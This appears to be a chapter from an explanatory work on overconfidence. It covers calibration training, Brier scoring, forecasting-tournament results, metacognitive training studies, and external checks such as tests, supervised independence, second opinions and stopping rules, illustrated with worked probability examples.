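Calibration training teaches people to state their confidence in numbers and shows them how often they were right. Teachers can score each prediction with the Brier score, which in its simplest form is

(stated probability − result)²

The result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, someone who says 70% will score 0.21 on average, and someone who says 95% will score 0.27. Forecasters do best by giving the probability they believe.

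In *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), people answered 200 questions in each of eleven sessions and got detailed feedback after every session. They improved considerably, but almost entirely after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) thought such quick learning meant people had simply adjusted the numbers they gave.

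The best evidence that the effect lasts comes from the forecasting tournament. Moore and colleagues randomly assigned some forecasters to an hour of online training in probability, which included a practice test and a warning about overconfidence. They also put some forecasters in online teams of about 15 people.

| | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
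| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

The one-hour training roughly halved overconfidence among people who worked alone, and the benefit lasted through the forecasting year of about nine months. More than half of the reduction came from lower confidence and the rest from better forecasts.

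But the forecasters were only slightly overconfident to start with, and nearly two thirds had a postgraduate degree. They also got scores for their forecasts all year, so we do not know how long the training would have worked without those scores. The result also does not show that an hour's training would halve Dev's 40-point error about his washing machine.

*Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* reports that overconfidence fell modestly after less than half an hour of training. In this exploratory study, 153 business students each made 52 forecasts about American college football over eleven weeks.

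Calibration training seems best suited to correcting an optimistic default. For example, the student who counted all three of her unsure quiz answers as right might learn to count only two, which would make her estimate correct. She still would not know which answers were wrong, but she would have a better idea of whether to attempt a harder test.

### Can people practise insight itself?

Calibration training mostly changes how confident people are overall. Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues (*Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, 2019) tried to train people to better tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Over eight sessions, 61 people judged which of two images was brighter and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. One group earned points for how well their confidence matched their accuracy, and the other for how well they did the task.

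The group that earned points for confidence became better calibrated and had higher metacognitive efficiency. Their calibration also improved on a memory task they had not practised, which suggests that insight might be a general skill people can train.

However, the scoring may have produced the improvement. Carpenter and colleagues treated the four ratings as probabilities of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. Someone who was guessing had a 50% chance of being right, so they would earn 0.50 points on average for a rating of 1, but 0.72 for a 2 or a 3. Before the training, people knew only that 1 meant "very low confidence", so they might reasonably have chosen it for a guess. They could then improve their calibration score just by learning that 1 meant they were sure they were wrong.

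Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022), in *Metacognitive Improvement*, noticed that people's confidence had jumped at the start of the first training session. They reanalysed the data from that session onwards and found no significant further benefit from the training. They then repeated the experiment with a consistent scale and rewards in every session, and found moderate evidence that the training did not improve metacognitive efficiency. The final sample had only 18 people, so a small benefit is still possible.

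Confidence seems to carry over from one task to another. *A low-dimensional approximation of optimal confidence* reports an experiment in which manipulating the feedback people received on one task changed their confidence on a different task, but not their accuracy. Misleading praise for one skill could therefore make people too confident about another.

### Looking for what is missing

Trying to explain how something works can show people that they do not understand it. Dunning describes a study by Rozenblit and Keil in which people said they understood helicopters, flush toilets and cylinder locks, but became less sure after trying to explain them. Before he opens his boiler, Dev could test his understanding by writing down each step of the repair and what each part does.

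This would probably work better for Ruth than for Maya, who can explain her wrong rule without hesitating. It also cannot reveal a danger that Dev has never heard of. The couple babyproofing their house need a list written by someone who knows about blind cords.

People can also ask how often similar attempts succeed. The trained forecasters learned to do this, and it gives people a starting point that does not depend on their opinion of themselves. If Dev found out that only four in ten first-time repairs like his succeed, he would start from a 40% chance of success instead of 80%. The forecasting website also made people give a probability to every possible outcome, so they had to consider more than the one they expected.

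### Testing the volunteers

Better self-knowledge cannot fully solve the mountain rescue team's problem, because people who happen to overrate themselves are more likely to volunteer. The team could instead give volunteers a practical test.

Suppose the test measures skill with half as much random error as people's self-estimates, and the pass mark is the skill the job needs:

| Who joins the team | Able people | Unsuitable people |
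|---|---|---|
| Every volunteer | 44 | 100 |
| Volunteers who pass | 34 | 14 |
| Anyone in the town who passes | 50 | 40 |

The test removes 86 unsuitable volunteers and ten able ones. It works much better than telling everyone to doubt themselves, which leaves 32 able volunteers and 47 unsuitable ones.

Testing the whole town instead of only volunteers finds more able people but also lets in more unsuitable ones, because some of the many people below the standard pass by luck. Most of them would not have volunteered, so even poor self-knowledge is useful alongside a test.

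Licences work in a similar way when the law requires people to pass a test before doing a job. But a licence shows only that someone once met the standard for the tasks on the test.

### Independence in steps

Supervisors can learn more by watching someone work over time. A student pilot flies with an instructor, who decides when she is ready to fly alone. She must then pass a test with an examiner before she can carry passengers, and needs more training and another test to fly in cloud. Surgical trainees begin by assisting, then operate with a surgeon beside them, and later with one nearby.

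A supervisor also has to decide how much evidence is enough. Suppose a trainee who is ready succeeds 95% of the time, and one who is not ready succeeds 60% of the time. The hospital lets trainees work alone after a certain number of successes in a row:

| Successes required | Unready trainees who pass first time | Ready trainees who pass first time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 60% |
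| 20 | Almost none | 36% |

A strict rule keeps out nearly every unready trainee but makes many ready ones wait. It is also poor at catching mistakes that are rare but fatal. A trainee who would make a fatal mistake once in a hundred attempts has a 90% chance of completing ten without one. This is one reason pilots practise engine failures in simulators, where an instructor can create emergencies as often as needed.

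### Second opinions and rules for stopping

A second person can catch mistakes the first cannot see. If two doctors each miss 20% of serious cases independently, together they will miss only 4%. If they learned the same wrong rule, they may miss the same 20%. Maya would gain nothing by showing her email to someone who also believes "and I" is correct.

People can also misuse second opinions by asking until somebody agrees. Suppose Dev wants to repair his boiler and each of his friends has a 20% chance of wrongly telling him to go ahead. If he asks five friends, there is a 67% chance that at least one will do so.

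In the forecasting tournament, teams were right more often than people working alone. Teams were also slightly less overconfident, but among untrained forecasters this difference was small enough to be due to chance. Moore and colleagues encouraged team members to give reasons and challenge each other, so a less critical group might not do as well.

A rule can also tell people when to stop, so that they do not have to judge their own chances in the middle of a task. For example, some hospitals tell staff to ask a colleague after two failed attempts to put in a drip. Suppose a junior doctor succeeds on 80% of attempts with half of her patients and on 10% with the other half, whose veins are difficult. Before she starts, she cannot tell which kind of patient she has. Her chance of success is

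- 45% on the first attempt
- 23% on the second, if the first fails
- 13% on the third, if the first two fail

After two failures, she may feel that she nearly had it. But the patient probably has difficult veins, and the rule makes her stop whether or not she realises this.

Airlines have similar rules for landing. Many require an aircraft to be on the right path and at the right speed by a set height, often 1,000 feet above the runway. If it is not, the pilots must climb away and try again, even if the captain is sure she can correct the approach. The most confident captain may be the most tempted to ignore the rule, so at many airlines either pilot can call off the landing.

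### What checks cost

Waiting for help can do harm. If an expert has a better chance of success than the person on the spot, waiting is worthwhile only if

(expert's chance − own chance) × (*G* + *L*) > cost of delay

Here *G* and *L* are the gain from success and the loss from failure, as in the attempt threshold.

Suppose a junior doctor has a 60% chance of doing a procedure safely and a senior colleague has a 95% chance. If *G* and *L* add up to 100, the colleague's help is worth 35. If waiting for the colleague does harm equal to 10, the junior doctor should still call. But if she thinks her own chance is 90%, she will value the help at only 5 and go ahead alone. A rule requiring her to call would prevent this mistake.

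If the patient cannot breathe and the harm from delay would be 50, the same rule would do harm, and she should go ahead even though her colleague is much more likely to succeed. Rules about calling for help therefore need exceptions for emergencies, but overconfident people may use those exceptions too often.

Tests and licences also exclude capable people, such as the ten able volunteers who failed the rescue test. Others may be unable to afford the course or may live too far from an examiner. If failure would do little harm, as with Hana's washing machine, requiring a licence would probably cost more than it saved.

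The assessors may also lack the skill. If Maya marked a grammar test, she would fail people who correctly wrote "to Anna and me". A second examiner does not necessarily solve this. In Kuhn's study, two experienced general practitioners scored each diagnosis, and their scores agreed almost perfectly (0.96, where 1 is perfect). That agreement shows that they used the same standard, but two examiners who shared Maya's rule would agree just as well.

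Objective results can help. Kuhn and colleagues describe report cards that show doctors how their results, such as how many patients die after surgery, compare with their colleagues' results. These have helped doctors improve some medical outcomes, although none yet exist for diagnosis. A hospital could also use them to check whether the surgeons its examiners passed do better. It would have to adjust for how ill each surgeon's patients were, because otherwise the best surgeons might look the worst for taking the hardest cases.
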